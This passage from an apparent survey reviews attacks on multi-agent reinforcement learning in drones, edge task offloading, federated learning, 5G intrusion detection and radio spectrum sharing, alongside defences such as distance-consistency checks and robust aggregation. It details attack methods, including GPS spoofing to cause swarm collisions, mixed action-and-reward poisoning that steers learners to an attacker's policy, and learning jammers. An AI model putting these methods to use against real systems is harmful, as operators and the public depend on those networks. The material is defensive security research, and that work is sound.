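with those of the critic from the stage before, and adjusted the new critic to keep the two distributions close. This is essentially the quantity that Rani and Franceschetti's detector averages, with the opposite sign and with $a'$ as the next action. The aim here is to stop a stronger attack from abruptly distorting what the critic has learned.

Under a constant GPS error, the drone reached its destination within 500 steps in 99 to 100 per cent of tests with the resulting policy, compared with 20 to 24 per cent for the best of the other robust methods. Several of those other methods did worse than a policy with no defence. Training against one kind of attack gave little protection against another, as with Pan and colleagues' grid controllers. A drone can reach its destination in time and still have conflicts on the way, so these percentages cannot be compared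 with Zongo and colleagues' near-miss counts.

Panda and colleagues also simulated an attacker who waits until the drone approaches an obstacle, then gradually shifts the drone's reported position away from the obstacle by up to 8 metres, so that the obstacle seems further away than it is. Most of the controllers still got the drone to its destination, but the new policy had the smallest gap between apparent and true clearance. Its median step count was also up to 22 per cent lower than that of the best robust alternative.

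Training included neither spoofing attack. However, the researchers chose among versions of the policy partly by testing them under a constant spoofing error, so this kind of attack was not entirely unseen.

### Swarms with hand-written rules

A false position can also cause collisions when the drones' controllers are hand-written rather than learned. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman attacked two such swarm controllers, called Vicsek and Olfati-Saber after their developers. Both combine a velocity towards the destination, one away from nearby drones and obstacles, and one that holds the formation together.

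In one simulated delivery, a drone was about to pass an obstacle on its right. The attacker spoofed the GPS of another drone in the swarm, which drifted to the right. The formation rule pulled the first drone after it, outweighing the rule for avoiding obstacles. The first drone hit the obstacle, although its own GPS was accurate and the spoofed drone hit nothing.

Yao and colleagues wrote software that searches for such attacks by varying which drone is spoofed, in which direction and for how long. The table shows the percentage of 100 missions in which the better of their two search tools found at least one successful attack.

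| Swarm size | Vicsek, 5 m error | Vicsek, 10 m error | Olfati-Saber, 5 m error | Olfati-Saber, 10 m error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 drones | 28 | 49 | 61 | 75 |
| 10 drones | 42 | 65 | 87 | 99 |
| 15 drones | 83 | 94 | 97 | 100 |

No collisions occurred without an attack. An attack also counted as successful if a drone stopped making progress, which happened when the Olfati-Saber controller trapped one between an obstacle and its neighbours. Larger swarms were more vulnerable because they were denser. Successful attacks lasted 1.15 seconds on average against Olfati-Saber, compared with 8 seconds against Vicsek.

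The attacker in these tests knows the swarm's route, its control algorithm and the obstacle's location, and can spoof one drone without affecting the rest. The simulation leaves out wind. Because of these assumptions, the percentages measure how often a weakness exists and don't predict how often an attack would work outdoors.

The results do not show that a MARL policy would fail in the same way. A learned policy might give collision avoidance more weight, or it might have a similar weakness that is harder to find because no engineer wrote down the competing rules. Developers of a hand-written controller can see which velocity outweighed the others and adjust its weight.

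### Checking positions against measured distances

Drones that can measure the distance to their neighbours can check the positions they receive. Suppose A reports that it is at (0, 0), B at (100, 0) and C at (0, 120), in metres. The measured distances are 120 between A and C, 160 between A and B, and 200 between B and C. The distance between A and C matches their reports, but B's reported position is 100 metres from A's and about 156 from C's. Both measurements involving B disagree with the reports, so B is the likely source of the error. With only A and B, the drones could not tell from the mismatch which report was wrong.

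Bi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detection and Mitigation of Position Spoofing Attacks on Cooperative UAV Swarm Formations*, extended this idea to whole swarms. If $\hat x_i$ is the position that drone $i$ reports, $\hat r_{ij}$ its measured distance from drone $j$, and $d$ the maximum measuring range, the check in effect requires

$$\left|\hat r_{ij}^{\,2} - \lVert \hat x_i - \hat x_j\rVert^2\right| < \left(\tfrac{d}{2}\right)^2$$

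for every pair of neighbours. A convex optimization program tests whether any set of positions satisfies all the conditions. If none does, at least one report must be false. To find the culprits, the algorithm adds suspects and their neighbours to a trusted group and clears them if the group remains consistent.

Malicious drones can work together to defeat a simple version of this check. Several of them claim to be close to an honest drone, so its measurements seem to contradict all of its neighbours. Bi and colleagues therefore developed a second version that also tests the members of a suspicious neighbourhood one at a time. It improved detection of colluding drones by up to 55 per cent over the comparison methods, but these were weak, and one picked suspects at random. As the number of malicious drones grew, both versions found a smaller share of them, because fewer reliable neighbours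 remained.

This check compares positions and distances at a single moment, so a slow drift gives the attacker no advantage. Small errors are a greater problem. With a measuring range of 300 metres, the limit on the right-hand side is 22,500. In the example with A, B and C, the difference for A and B is 160² − 100² = 15,600, which is below the limit, so B's 60-metre error would pass. Bi and colleagues note that operators can adjust the limit to suit their equipment, but operators would have to tighten it a great deal to catch the 5- and 10-metre errors that caused collisions in Yao and colleagues' swarms.

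Some defences look for a Byzantine drone that sends different positions to different neighbours. These defences would not detect GPS spoofing, because a drone with a spoofed GPS signal sends every neighbour the same false position.

*Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct suspect GPS positions as well as detect them. When measured distances suggest that a drone's position may be wrong, trusted neighbours help estimate its true position, and the drone combines this estimate with its GPS reading. Cooperation uses energy and bandwidth, so each drone also chooses how widely to cooperate based on the expected risk.

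The researchers simulated 500 drones, of which 20 per cent could report false positions, and spoofed one drone so that it drifted at about 12 metres per second for three seconds. During the attack, their method had a lower defence cost than three simpler strategies, including one in which every drone always cooperated. Defence cost combines delay, energy use and the risk from position errors, so it does not show how many collisions the method would prevent.

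Zongo and colleagues' drones receive positions but do not measure distances, so they would need extra equipment to use such a check. A corrected position could then replace the false one before it reached the learned policy. None of these studies tested that combination.

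## Task offloading in edge computing

A phone, camera or sensor often has more computation to do than its processor and battery can handle. In task offloading, it sends some of this work to a server at a nearby base station. Whether this saves time depends on what other devices do, because they share the radio channels and the server.

Suppose a phone needs 0.4 seconds to complete a task itself. Sending the task to the server takes 0.1 seconds, and the server's only processor completes it in another 0.1. A phone that offloads alone gets its result after 0.2 seconds. If five phones each send a task at once over separate channels, the server processes them one by one, and the last result arrives after 0.6 seconds. The fourth and fifth phones would have finished sooner by computing their own tasks, but the number of phones that will offload isn't known in advance.

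### What each device observes and decides

Gebrekidan, Stein and Norman (2024), in *Combinatorial Client-Master Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading*, describe a representative system. They simulated 50 devices and one base station with ten radio sub-channels and a server with eight processors. Each device has its own agent, which observes seven numbers:

- the size of its current task, the computation needed per bit, and the deadline;
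- the quality of its radio channel;
- its maximum transmission power and processor speed;
- its battery level.

The agent chooses whether to request offloading, how much power to use for transmission, and how fast to run the device's processor if the task stays on the device. Another agent, the master, runs at the base station. If more than ten devices request offloading, or their tasks exceed the server's storage, the master decides which requests to accept. The other devices compute their tasks themselves.

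An offloaded task takes

$$T = T_{\text{ser}} + \max(T_{\text{off}},\ T_{\text{ear}})$$

seconds, where $T_{\text{off}}$ is the time needed to send it, $T_{\text{ear}}$ is the time at which a processor becomes free, and $T_{\text{ser}}$ is the computing time. The other devices affect the result through $T_{\text{ear}}$. All agents learn from a common reward,

$$r = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( \lambda_1 T_n + \lambda_2 E_n + \text{penalty}_n \right),$$

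where $T_n$ and $E_n$ are the time and energy that device $n$ spends on its task, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set their relative weight. The penalty applies when a device misses its deadline or its battery falls below a minimum.

In the simulation, this system earned more reward and let fewer tasks expire than MADDPG, a common multi-agent actor-critic method, but it left more devices with low batteries in longer runs. The settings were unrealistic because, as stated, an average task needs about 26 seconds on one of the server's processors, while every deadline is under a second. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the learning method than about real network performance.

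Other designs have no master. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Mobile Edge Computing Systems* (Tang and Wong, 2020), each of 50 simulated devices chooses among five servers without knowing the other devices' tasks or decisions. Each device observes its own task and queues, and the recent load on each server. Compared with several earlier algorithms, the method reduced the share of tasks that missed their deadlines by 86.4 to 95.4 per cent and the average delay by 18.0 to 30.1 per cent.

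### Deployment status and attack surface

Both systems ran only in simulation, and neither study tested an attack. Their designs do suggest where an attacker could interfere.

In Tang and Wong's design, an attacker who made a busy server look idle could draw many devices to it at once. In the design with a master, the attacker could be one of the devices. The master chooses partly based on the task size and deadline that each device reports, so a device might gain a sub-channel by misreporting them, much as the colluding vehicles in Monaco gained green lights. There are only ten sub-channels, so each successful false report could take one from an honest device.

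Poisoning is a particular concern in task offloading because developers may want agents to keep learning from measured delays and energy use as demand changes. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, but the attacks below are meant to change the agents' ordinary behaviour.

### Learning from noisy rewards

Xu, Feriani and Hossain (2021), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading Under Uncertainty*, measured what happens when the rewards of offloading agents are wrong by accident. The system had several learners in simulation. Each device could divide its work between its own processor and the server, and its agent chose how much power to spend on each. The agent observed the length of its queue and the quality of its radio link. Its reward was

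$$r_m = -w_1\,(p_m^{\text{off}} + p_m^{\text{loc}}) - w_2 B_m,$$

where $p_m^{\text{off}}$ and $p_m^{\text{loc}}$ are the two power levels, $B_m$ is the amount of work still waiting, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights. More power shortens the queue but uses more energy.

The study replaced each reward with a random value centred on the true one. In one comparison, stronger noise lowered the agents' collective reward from about −25 to −50.

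One study compared DDPG, in which each device learns independently, with robust MADDPG, which trains the agents against an imaginary opponent called "nature" to prepare them for errors in the rewards. With noisy rewards, robust MADDPG converged after about 300 training runs, while DDPG needed close to 2,000. Without noise, DDPG learned faster and performed better. With four agents and noisy rewards, both methods reached about the same reward, although robust MADDPG's results varied less. Its advantage may therefore shrink as more devices join.

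Nobody attacked this system, and random noise is a milder problem than poisoning. Suppose offloading earns an average reward of −2 and local computing earns −3. Noise that averages to zero may hide the difference for a while, but more data will reveal it. If an attacker subtracts 1.5 from every reward for offloading, the average falls to −3.5, and more data only makes the agent more certain of the wrong choice.

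### An attacker between the agents and their environment

Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed what an attacker can achieve against several agents that are still learning. The attacker sits between the agents and the environment and sees every state, action and reward. Without the agents' knowledge, it can replace actions before they reach the environment and rewards before they reach the agents.

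The attacker has a target policy $\pi^\dagger$, which specifies the action it wants each agent to take in each state. Training consists of $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $m$ agents. The attack loss is the number of decisions that depart from the target:

$$\text{Loss} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[a_{i,h}^k \ne \pi_{i,h}^\dagger(s_h^k)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The attack cost measures how much the attacker had to change:

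$$\text{Cost} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( \mathbb{1}\big[\tilde a_{i,h}^k \ne a_{i,h}^k\big] + \big|\tilde r_{i,h}^k - r_{i,h}^k\big| \Big),$$

where $\tilde a$ and $\tilde r$ are the action and reward after any interference.

Liu and Lai call an attack successful if its loss grows more slowly than the total number of steps, $T = KH$, so that the share of off-target decisions shrinks towards zero. They call a successful attack efficient if its cost also grows more slowly than $T$. The attacker then interferes less and less often, because the agents increasingly choose the target actions themselves.

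### Why changing only actions or only rewards can fail

Liu and Lai proved that an attacker who can change only actions cannot achieve certain targets, even if the attacker knows everything about the environment. Their example is a one-step game in which two agents, A and B, always receive the same reward.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| A defects | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1 |

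The attacker wants both agents to defect, which gives them 0.1, the lowest reward in the game. It can turn every other pair of actions into joint defection, but then the agents receive 0.1 whatever they choose, so they have no reason to prefer defecting. To give them one, the attacker would sometimes have to replace joint defection with a pair of actions that has a higher reward. It would have to keep doing this after the agents had learned to defect, so the number of changes would grow in proportion to $T$.

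An attacker who can change only rewards could give every unwanted action a huge negative reward, but rewards outside the normal range are easy to detect. Liu and Lai therefore required the altered rewards to stay between 0 and 1 on average, and found another game in which the attack fails.

This game has two steps, and the attacker wants both agents to defect in each. Joint defection in the first step pays 0.2. It leads with 90 per cent probability to a poor state, where defecting again pays 0.1, and otherwise to a good state, where it pays 0.9. Any other choice in the first step reverses these probabilities. Suppose the attacker cuts the first-step reward for every other choice to zero. Agents who defect throughout then earn an average of

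$$0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.38.$$

If one of them cooperates in the first step and both defect in the second, each earns

$$0 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82.$$

Cooperating at first still yields more reward because it leads to the better state. The attacker can't lower the zero reward any further, so it would have to keep altering rewards on the path it wants the agents to follow, and the cost would again grow with $T$.

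Either attack alone can sometimes achieve less demanding targets. Changing actions is enough if, in every state, the attacker can substitute a joint action that is worse for every agent than the target action. Changing rewards is enough if the variation in rewards is small compared with the rewards for the target actions.

### How the mixed attack succeeds

The mixed attack changes both actions and rewards. If an agent chooses its target action, the attacker does nothing. If the agent chooses any other action, the attacker replaces it with the target action and sets the agent's reward to zero.

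In the two-step game, an agent that tries to cooperate in the first step now receives 0 for that step, and the environment responds as if it had defected. The agent's average total is 0 + 0.18 = 0.18, compared with 0.38 for defecting. Replacing the action stops the agent from reaching the better state, and replacing the reward makes the attempt unattractive.

Liu and Lai proved that the expected loss and cost satisfy

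$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Loss}] \le \frac{m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{Cost}] \le \frac{2m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}}.$$

Here $R_{\min}$ is the lowest average reward that a target action gives any agent, and it must be above zero. $\mathcal{R}(T)$ is an upper limit on each agent's regret, the reward it misses by not following the best fixed policy from the start. A good learning algorithm's regret grows more slowly than $T$.

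Suppose there are two agents, $R_{\min} = 0.1$ and $\mathcal{R}(T) = \sqrt{T}$. After a million steps, on average at most 20,000 of the agents' two million decisions (1 per cent) are off target. After 100 million steps, the limit falls to 0.1 per cent. A better learner has lower regret, which tightens these limits and lets an attacker steer it more reliably with false rewards.

The attacker needs no advance knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm. If it knows what it wants to maximize but not which policy would do so, it can find out by overriding every action in the first part of training. Against the V-learning algorithm, the loss and cost then grow as $K^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

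Simulations over ten million episodes agreed with the theory. In the two-step game, the cost and loss of the mixed attack grew more slowly than $T$, while those of the two simpler attacks grew in proportion to $T$. In another game, three robots collected cans and the attacker tried either to increase the first robot's reward or to reduce the other two's. The attacker did nearly as well when it had to find its own target as when it already knew the target.

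The games Liu and Lai tested had at most eight states, which the agents observed in full, and the attacker controlled every action and reward. An attacker would have less control over an offloading network. Malicious software at the base station could refuse requests to offload without raising suspicion, because refusals are ordinary in Gebrekidan and colleagues' design. It could also falsify the common reward, but it could not secretly make a device send a task that the device had decided to compute itself. Judging from this design, an attacker at the base station could probably block offloading more easily than force it. Liu and Lai did not test offloading or any defence.

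### Workers that take the wrong action

A participant can corrupt learning without controlling anyone else's data. In *Ubiquitous Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge*, Zhao, Peña Queralta and colleagues (2020) studied 16 workers that collected experience for one policy. Every five steps, the system used their combined experience to update the policy and sent the new version to every worker. The workers played separate copies of the Atari games Pong and Breakout, so the system had one learner and no offloading task.

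Byzantine workers in this experiment are faulty rather than malicious. A worker sometimes performs the opposite of the action the policy selects, without detecting the error. Training then presumably attributes the result to the selected action instead of the one performed, as also happens in action poisoning.

In Pong, one worker that always took the opposite action stopped the policy from improving, although the other 15 worked correctly. The researchers then made the errors less frequent. The table gives errors as a percentage of one worker's actions, so 10 per cent could mean one worker that errs in a tenth of its actions or two that each err in a twentieth.

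| Wrong actions | Pong | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Training failed | Not reported |
| 10% | Learned, with slight instability | Training failed |
| 5% | About as good as without errors | Not reported |
| 2.5% | Not reported | Acceptable |

Learning in Breakout stopped when 10 per cent of one worker's actions contained errors, which is about 0.6 per cent of all actions across the 16 workers. The total number of errors mattered more than how they were divided among workers.

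The paper's broader claims should be treated with caution because its conclusion describes simulated robot arms that do not appear in its experiments. The results also come from one algorithm and two games. They show that a shared policy can be fragile, but not what fraction of devices would have to be faulty to disrupt an offloading system.

### When one update outweighs the rest

In federated reinforcement learning, devices send a server only their policy's parameters. Anwar and Raychowdhury (2021), in *Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries*, consider several learners that each act in their own environment and try to agree on one policy. The server gives device $i$ a weighted average of everyone's parameters,

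$$\theta_i^{+} = \alpha\,\theta_i + \frac{1-\alpha}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \theta_j,$$

where $n$ is the number of devices. As training proceeds, $\alpha$ falls to $1/n$ and the result becomes a plain average.

A plain average gives a single participant a great deal of power. Suppose three honest devices want to change a parameter by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and a Byzantine device sends −9. The average is

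$$\frac{1.0 + 1.1 + 0.9 - 9}{4} = -1.5,$$

so the parameter moves in the opposite direction from the one all three honest devices want. The median, which is halfway between the two middle values, is 0.95. If the attacker sent −9,000 instead, the average would drop to about −2,249 but the median would still be 0.95.

An attacker who wants to be less conspicuous could send an update of −3, which would bring the average to zero and stop learning. Anwar and Raychowdhury developed an attack that similarly tries to cancel what the other devices have learned, so that the common policy doesn't favor good actions over bad ones. They report that it did more damage than common attacks in grid-based games and drone navigation, and that their modified training algorithm still produced nearly optimal policies when attackers took part.

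The median is a simple form of robust aggregation, which combines updates so that a few bad ones cannot move the result far. It works only if most participants are honest. With three honest devices and three that send −9, the median would be −4.05, halfway between −9 and the lowest honest value, 0.9. If a server lets anyone register many devices, an attacker can therefore defeat this protection, as happened with the traffic signals when one vehicle could pose as ten.

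Robust aggregation also assumes that honest updates resemble one another. Devices that offload tasks may have good reasons to differ. Suppose two phones near the base station send updates of 1.0 and 1.1, which make offloading more likely. Two phones at the edge of its range send −2.0 and −2.2, because transmitting drains their batteries. All four are honest. If a Byzantine device now joins them and sends any number $x$ between −2.0 and 1.0, the sorted updates are

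$$-2.2,\quad -2.0,\quad x,\quad 1.0,\quad 1.1.$$

The median is $x$, so the attacker alone decides the result, and its update looks more moderate than any honest one. If the four honest updates had all been between 0.9 and 1.1, the median would have stayed in that range whatever the attacker sent.

Differences between devices' data cause problems even without an attacker. If three phones are near the base station and two are far away, the median would always follow the nearby group, and an outlier filter would discard the distant phones' honest updates. Anwar and Raychowdhury point out that a common policy may also serve some devices badly if their goals conflict, which is the same harm an attacker would try to cause. The server could train a separate policy for each group of similar devices, but an attacker would then need fewer devices to form a majority in one group.

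### A test of cooperative intrusion detection for 5G

An intrusion detection system examines network traffic and flags likely attacks. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Distributed 5G Security* (Chizengwe and Ndlovu, 2026) tests one with three learning agents, representing a 5G network's radio equipment, edge servers and core. Each agent observes about a third of the data describing a connection and votes to allow or flag it. The majority decides, and all three agents receive the same reward.

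The study is weak evidence about 5G networks. Its data come from two public collections of network traffic, published in 2009 and 2015, that contain no 5G traffic. Dividing each record into thirds does not reproduce what the three parts of a real network would observe. The agents' decisions also do not affect which record comes next, so the task is closer to ordinary classification than to control. The researchers acknowledge these limits and that each result comes from a single run.

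They call one of their attacks Byzantine poisoning, but they applied it after training, when the policies were fixed. The attack added random noise of up to 0.1 to an agent's observations, which range from 0 to 1. They also altered rewards, but this had no effect because the agents were no longer learning. The experiment therefore measured tolerance to noisy observations and provides no evidence about poisoning.

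The other attack was FGSM with full knowledge of the policies. The table shows the percentage of connections that the system classified correctly.

| Condition | 2009 data (NSL-KDD) | 2015 data (UNSW-NB15) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.94 | 85.15 |
| Random noise, 20% setting | 84.91 | 82.53 |
| FGSM, budget of 0.20 | 46.80 | 39.89 |

Under FGSM, the system also flagged 85 per cent of the harmless traffic in the 2015 data, compared with 24.5 per cent without an attack. On the 2009 data, a perturbation budget of only 0.05 reduced accuracy to 66.82 per cent. These effects are large enough to suggest a real weakness, even though they come from single runs. But the attacker could alter the normalized data directly, and the study did not check whether anyone could produce real traffic with those values.

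The 20 per cent noise setting did less harm than the 5 and 10 per cent settings on both datasets, which may be chance. The results also do not show that Byzantine faults are less dangerous than FGSM, because the noise was smaller, random and intermittent.

Majority voting may explain part of the difference between the two attacks. When three agents cast yes-or-no votes, one wrong vote cannot change the result if the other two are right. FGSM can alter the observations of all three agents at once, so it can make most of the votes wrong.

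## Radios that share spectrum and exchange messages

In Gebrekidan and colleagues' offloading system, a base station decided which devices could transmit. In a large network, no controller can track every radio's situation from moment to moment, so each radio may have to choose its own channel (a band of frequencies) and transmission power. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) found in *Applications of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Future Internet* that these two choices had received more attention than any other use of MARL in networks. Most of the designs they surveyed train cooperating agents together, then let each one act on its own.

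### How one radio's choice affects another

A radio's data rate depends on how strong its signal is compared with everything else in the channel. For radio $k$ the rate is

$$r_k = \log_2\left(1 + \frac{P_k\, g_{kk}}{\sigma^2 + \sum_{j} P_j\, g_{kj}}\right),$$

where $P_k$ is its power, $g_{kk}$ is the fraction of that power that reaches its receiver, and $\sigma^2$ is background noise. The sum covers every other transmitter in the same channel, and $g_{kj}$ is the fraction of transmitter $j$'s power that reaches radio $k$'s receiver.

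Suppose the signals from two radios, A and B, each reach both receivers with a strength of 15, and the noise is 1. The table gives the radios' rates in bits per second per hertz of bandwidth.

| Situation | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate channels | 4.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| Same channel | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.91 |
| Same channel, A doubles its power | 1.52 | 0.57 | 2.09 |
| Same channel, both double their power | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.95 |

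If each radio learned only from its own rate, A and B would both learn to raise their power, and both would use twice the energy for almost no benefit. Rewarding both radios for the total rate gives them a reason to use separate channels instead.

An outsider can add to the sum in the formula by transmitting, without breaking into any device or altering any data. A jammer that reaches both receivers with a strength of 15 in both channels cuts the total from 8.00 to 1.91, just as if the radios had collided. In many designs the measured rate is part of the agent's observation and determines its reward, so one transmission can change both. If the agents are still learning, jamming is therefore a form of poisoning.

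### Deployment status

It is unclear whether any operating network uses MARL to assign channels or power. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Distributed Networks for 6G*, a survey of designs for mobile networks expected after 2030, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) still discuss the method's potential for deployment. Researchers simulated the attacks on learning radios described below, mostly between 2019 and 2021. These attacks need only a transmitter and a receiver, though an attacker might also reach a learned controller through the software that runs a mobile network.

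### Making a free channel seem busy

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019) showed how an attacker can falsify a radio's observations without touching it. The victim was a single transmitter that used a neural network to predict whether a channel was free. The network had learned from labelled examples rather than by reinforcement learning.

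At the start of each time slot, the transmitter briefly senses the channel and sends data if the channel seems free. The receiver confirms a successful transmission with a short acknowledgement at the end of the slot. The attacker can detect these acknowledgements without decoding them. It trains its own network to predict, from what it senses at its own location, when a transmission would succeed. When it predicts success, it transmits during the sensing period, so the transmitter finds the channel busy and does not send.

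If the victim later retrains on its sensing data, the attacker can falsify that data in the same way. The table shows the victim's throughput as a percentage of what it would achieve if it detected every free slot.

| Attack | Throughput (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 98.96 |
| Transmit during sensing | 3.13 |
| Jam the data, using the same energy | 41.67 |
| Falsify the retraining data, then stop | 87.27 |
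| Falsify the retraining data, then jam the data | 37.27 |
| Falsify the retraining data, then transmit during sensing | 2.72 |

Transmitting during sensing did more harm than jamming the data because the sensing period is much shorter, so the attacker could interfere with many more slots using the same energy. The attacker's signal also never collides with the victim's data, so a defender that monitors only data transmissions would find no jamming signal.

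As a defence, the transmitter deliberately made some wrong decisions in the slots where its network was most certain. This corrupted the examples the attacker was learning from, and throughput under the sensing attack rose from 3.13 to 76.04 per cent.

With several learners, the same attack could make the radios interfere with one another. Suppose A and B normally use separate channels, and a short signal makes both sense channel 1 as busy. If both move to channel 2, their total rate falls from 8.00 to 1.91 while the jammer is silent. This is an inference from the example above, and Sagduyu and colleagues did not test such a system.

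### A jammer that learns from one radio

A jammer that can't cover every channel has to predict where its victim will transmit. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent to choose among 16 channels whose quality changed in a pattern it didn't know. The agent was rewarded +1 for a good channel and −1 for a bad one, and it observed only the channel it had chosen. Without an attack, it chose a good channel about 95 per cent of the time, or more than 85 per cent when it picked a random channel in a tenth of the time slots to keep learning.

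The jammer was also a reinforcement learner. It started with no knowledge of the victim's policy or the channels, and could jam one channel per slot. Its reward was highest when it chose the same good channel as the victim, and lowest when the victim used a good channel without interference.

At first the jammer only listened, so the victim had no reason to change its behaviour. It then alternated between attacking and pausing to retrain, in cycles short enough to prevent the victim from learning a completely new policy under attack. The jammer stopped learning whenever the victim did badly, because a victim that often picks bad channels gives misleading examples. The researchers expected the attack to reduce the victim's accuracy significantly and proposed three defences that make the victim's choices harder to learn.

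### A jammer against two learners

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control* (Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar, 2021) extends this work to two learning transmitters that share four channels. Each transmitter can stay silent or send on one channel at one of five power levels, which gives it 21 possible actions. It observes its own recent rates and choices. A central unit trains both transmitters with parameter sharing and uses their total rate as the common reward. After training, each transmitter acts on its own.

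The jammer can block two channels at once, transmitting in each at the full power of one transmitter. It has no information about the victims' network or the state of the channels, but it can overhear the receivers' feedback and calculate the total rate from it. Its reward is the negative of that rate.

The jammer can't tell much from this reward about which channels the victims used, and it can't listen while it is transmitting, so it spends some slots only listening. In those slots it measures the interference in each channel and records the two busiest as if it had chosen them and received a reward of 0. This is a good score, because jamming brings a negative reward whenever any data get through. The jammer therefore learns to pick those two channels the next time it encounters the same history.

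The total rate fell from about 8.4 before the attack to below 1.5 after the jammer had trained, a loss of more than 80 per cent. This was close to the effect of an ideal jammer that always picked the right channels. A jammer that picked two channels at random did much less harm. The learning jammer needed 20,000 slots of training, compared with the victims' 500,000.

The study did not repeat the attack on a single learner under matching conditions, so it can't show whether cooperation made the victims more vulnerable. One possible weakness in its design is that both transmitters use copies of the same network, so what the jammer learns about one may help it predict the other.

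### Why retraining taught the radios to stay silent

The central unit could respond to the attack by retraining the victims while the jammer continued, but this failed. In one simulation, the total rate fluctuated for about 500,000 slots and then collapsed because the agents had learned to stay silent far more often than they transmitted.

The common reward helps to explain this result, which occurred without the jammer altering any stored reward or training update. Suppose A transmits alone at a rate of 4 and B stays silent. Both receive a reward of 4. When two of the four channels are jammed and the others are often poor, one radio transmitting alone may be among the better outcomes, so the shared network learns to associate silence with high rewards. But if both copies then stay silent, the common reward is zero.

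Wang and colleagues' defence relies on the fact that a network retrains for some time before it collapses. The central unit saved 72 versions of the network during training. For each version, it counted how often the radios moved from one channel to another at a given level of reward. It then sent both transmitters the eight versions whose movement patterns had the least in common. The transmitters used these versions in rotation and continued to train them, so no version trained long enough at a stretch to collapse.

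With this defence, the average total rate rose above 5, about 60 per cent of its value before the attack. The rate did not jump until about 850,000 slots after the central unit sent out the eight versions, when the transmitters were beginning their second rotation.

By then the jammer made few random choices and listened in only about 2.5 per cent of slots, which may have slowed its response to a change of policy. A jammer that resumed heavy listening whenever the victims' rate rose might do better. The researchers also did not report how the rotating policies would perform against random jamming, which does not learn and so can't be misled.

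### Several jammers with the power of one

In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Attacks for Multi-Channel Communications* (2022), a MARL team of jammers tries to disrupt a sender that can use more than one channel. The sender follows a programmed strategy instead of learning one, so the experiment measures how much cooperation helps the attackers, not how vulnerable MARL victims are.

The team did better than a single learning jammer under the same power limit, so its advantage did not come from having more power.

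One possible reason is that several small decisions are easier to learn than one large one. If the attackers have four transmitters and 16 channels, a single agent controlling all four must choose among $16^4 = 65{,}536$ combinations, whereas each member of a team chooses among 16. But the members must also learn to avoid jamming the same channel, which wastes power, and each one's best choice changes as the others learn. Dividing the decision therefore helps only if having fewer options makes learning easier by more than the need to coordinate makes it harder.

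The result means that a limit on the attacker's total power does not fully describe the threat. Tests with one jammer may underestimate what several weak transmitters could do with the same energy.

### Decoys for jammers and eavesdroppers

Radios can also use MARL to mislead an attacker. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Multi-User Collaborative Jamming Deception for UAV Communications*, consider drones facing a reactive jammer, which transmits when it detects a signal. The drones deliberately expose activity in a decoy band to attract part of the jammer's power. In the earlier example, a jammer with a received strength of 15 cuts a radio's rate from 4.00 to 0.95. If the decoy drew away half of the jammer's power, the rate would rise to 1.47. The decoy uses some of the drones' energy and spectrum, so it is worthwhile only if the jammer responds to it.

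*Multi-Agent-Driven Cognitive Secure Communications in Satellite-Terrestrial Networks* (2026) applies a similar idea to eavesdroppers who try to infer how satellites and ground stations use the spectrum. Cooperating agents first schedule the satellites and frequency slots. A generative adversarial network, which learns to imitate real data, then produces a false pattern of spectrum use. Another learned controller divides power between the real signals and the decoys. In simulation, this approach improved security and used less power than the comparison methods.

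The attackers in that study listen without jamming. But Wang and colleagues' jammer also depended on listening to find the busiest channels, so decoys might slow its learning too, though neither study tested this.

### Choosing which message to alter

Radios also carry messages that other agents rely on, such as a drone's position or a robot's report of what it has observed. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) examines how an attacker with limited opportunities should choose which of these messages to alter. The attacker has full knowledge of the agents' networks and can alter some of the messages that one agent receives, each by a total distance of at most 1.

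The attack starts with a loss $L$, which rises as the victim becomes more likely to act badly. For the message that agent $i$ receives from agent $j$, the attacker adds up the sizes of the gradients for all the numbers in the message:

$$P_{ij} = \sum_{k} \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ij,k}} \right|.$$

A high score means a small change to the message has a large effect. Suppose the gradients are 0.2 and −0.1 for a message from B, and 0.6 and 0.5 for one from C. Their scores are 0.3 and 1.1, so the attacker alters C's message.

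To choose a target, the attacker adds up the highest of these message scores for each agent and picks the agent with the largest total. It attacks only if that total exceeds a threshold, and then uses PGD to compute how to change the selected messages.

### Confident agents make better targets

The choice of loss mattered a great deal. The usual loss makes the agent's preferred action less probable. Standen and colleagues proposed two alternatives. Maximum loss pushes the agent towards the action it considers worst, and weighted loss favours each action in proportion to how much worse it is than the best one.

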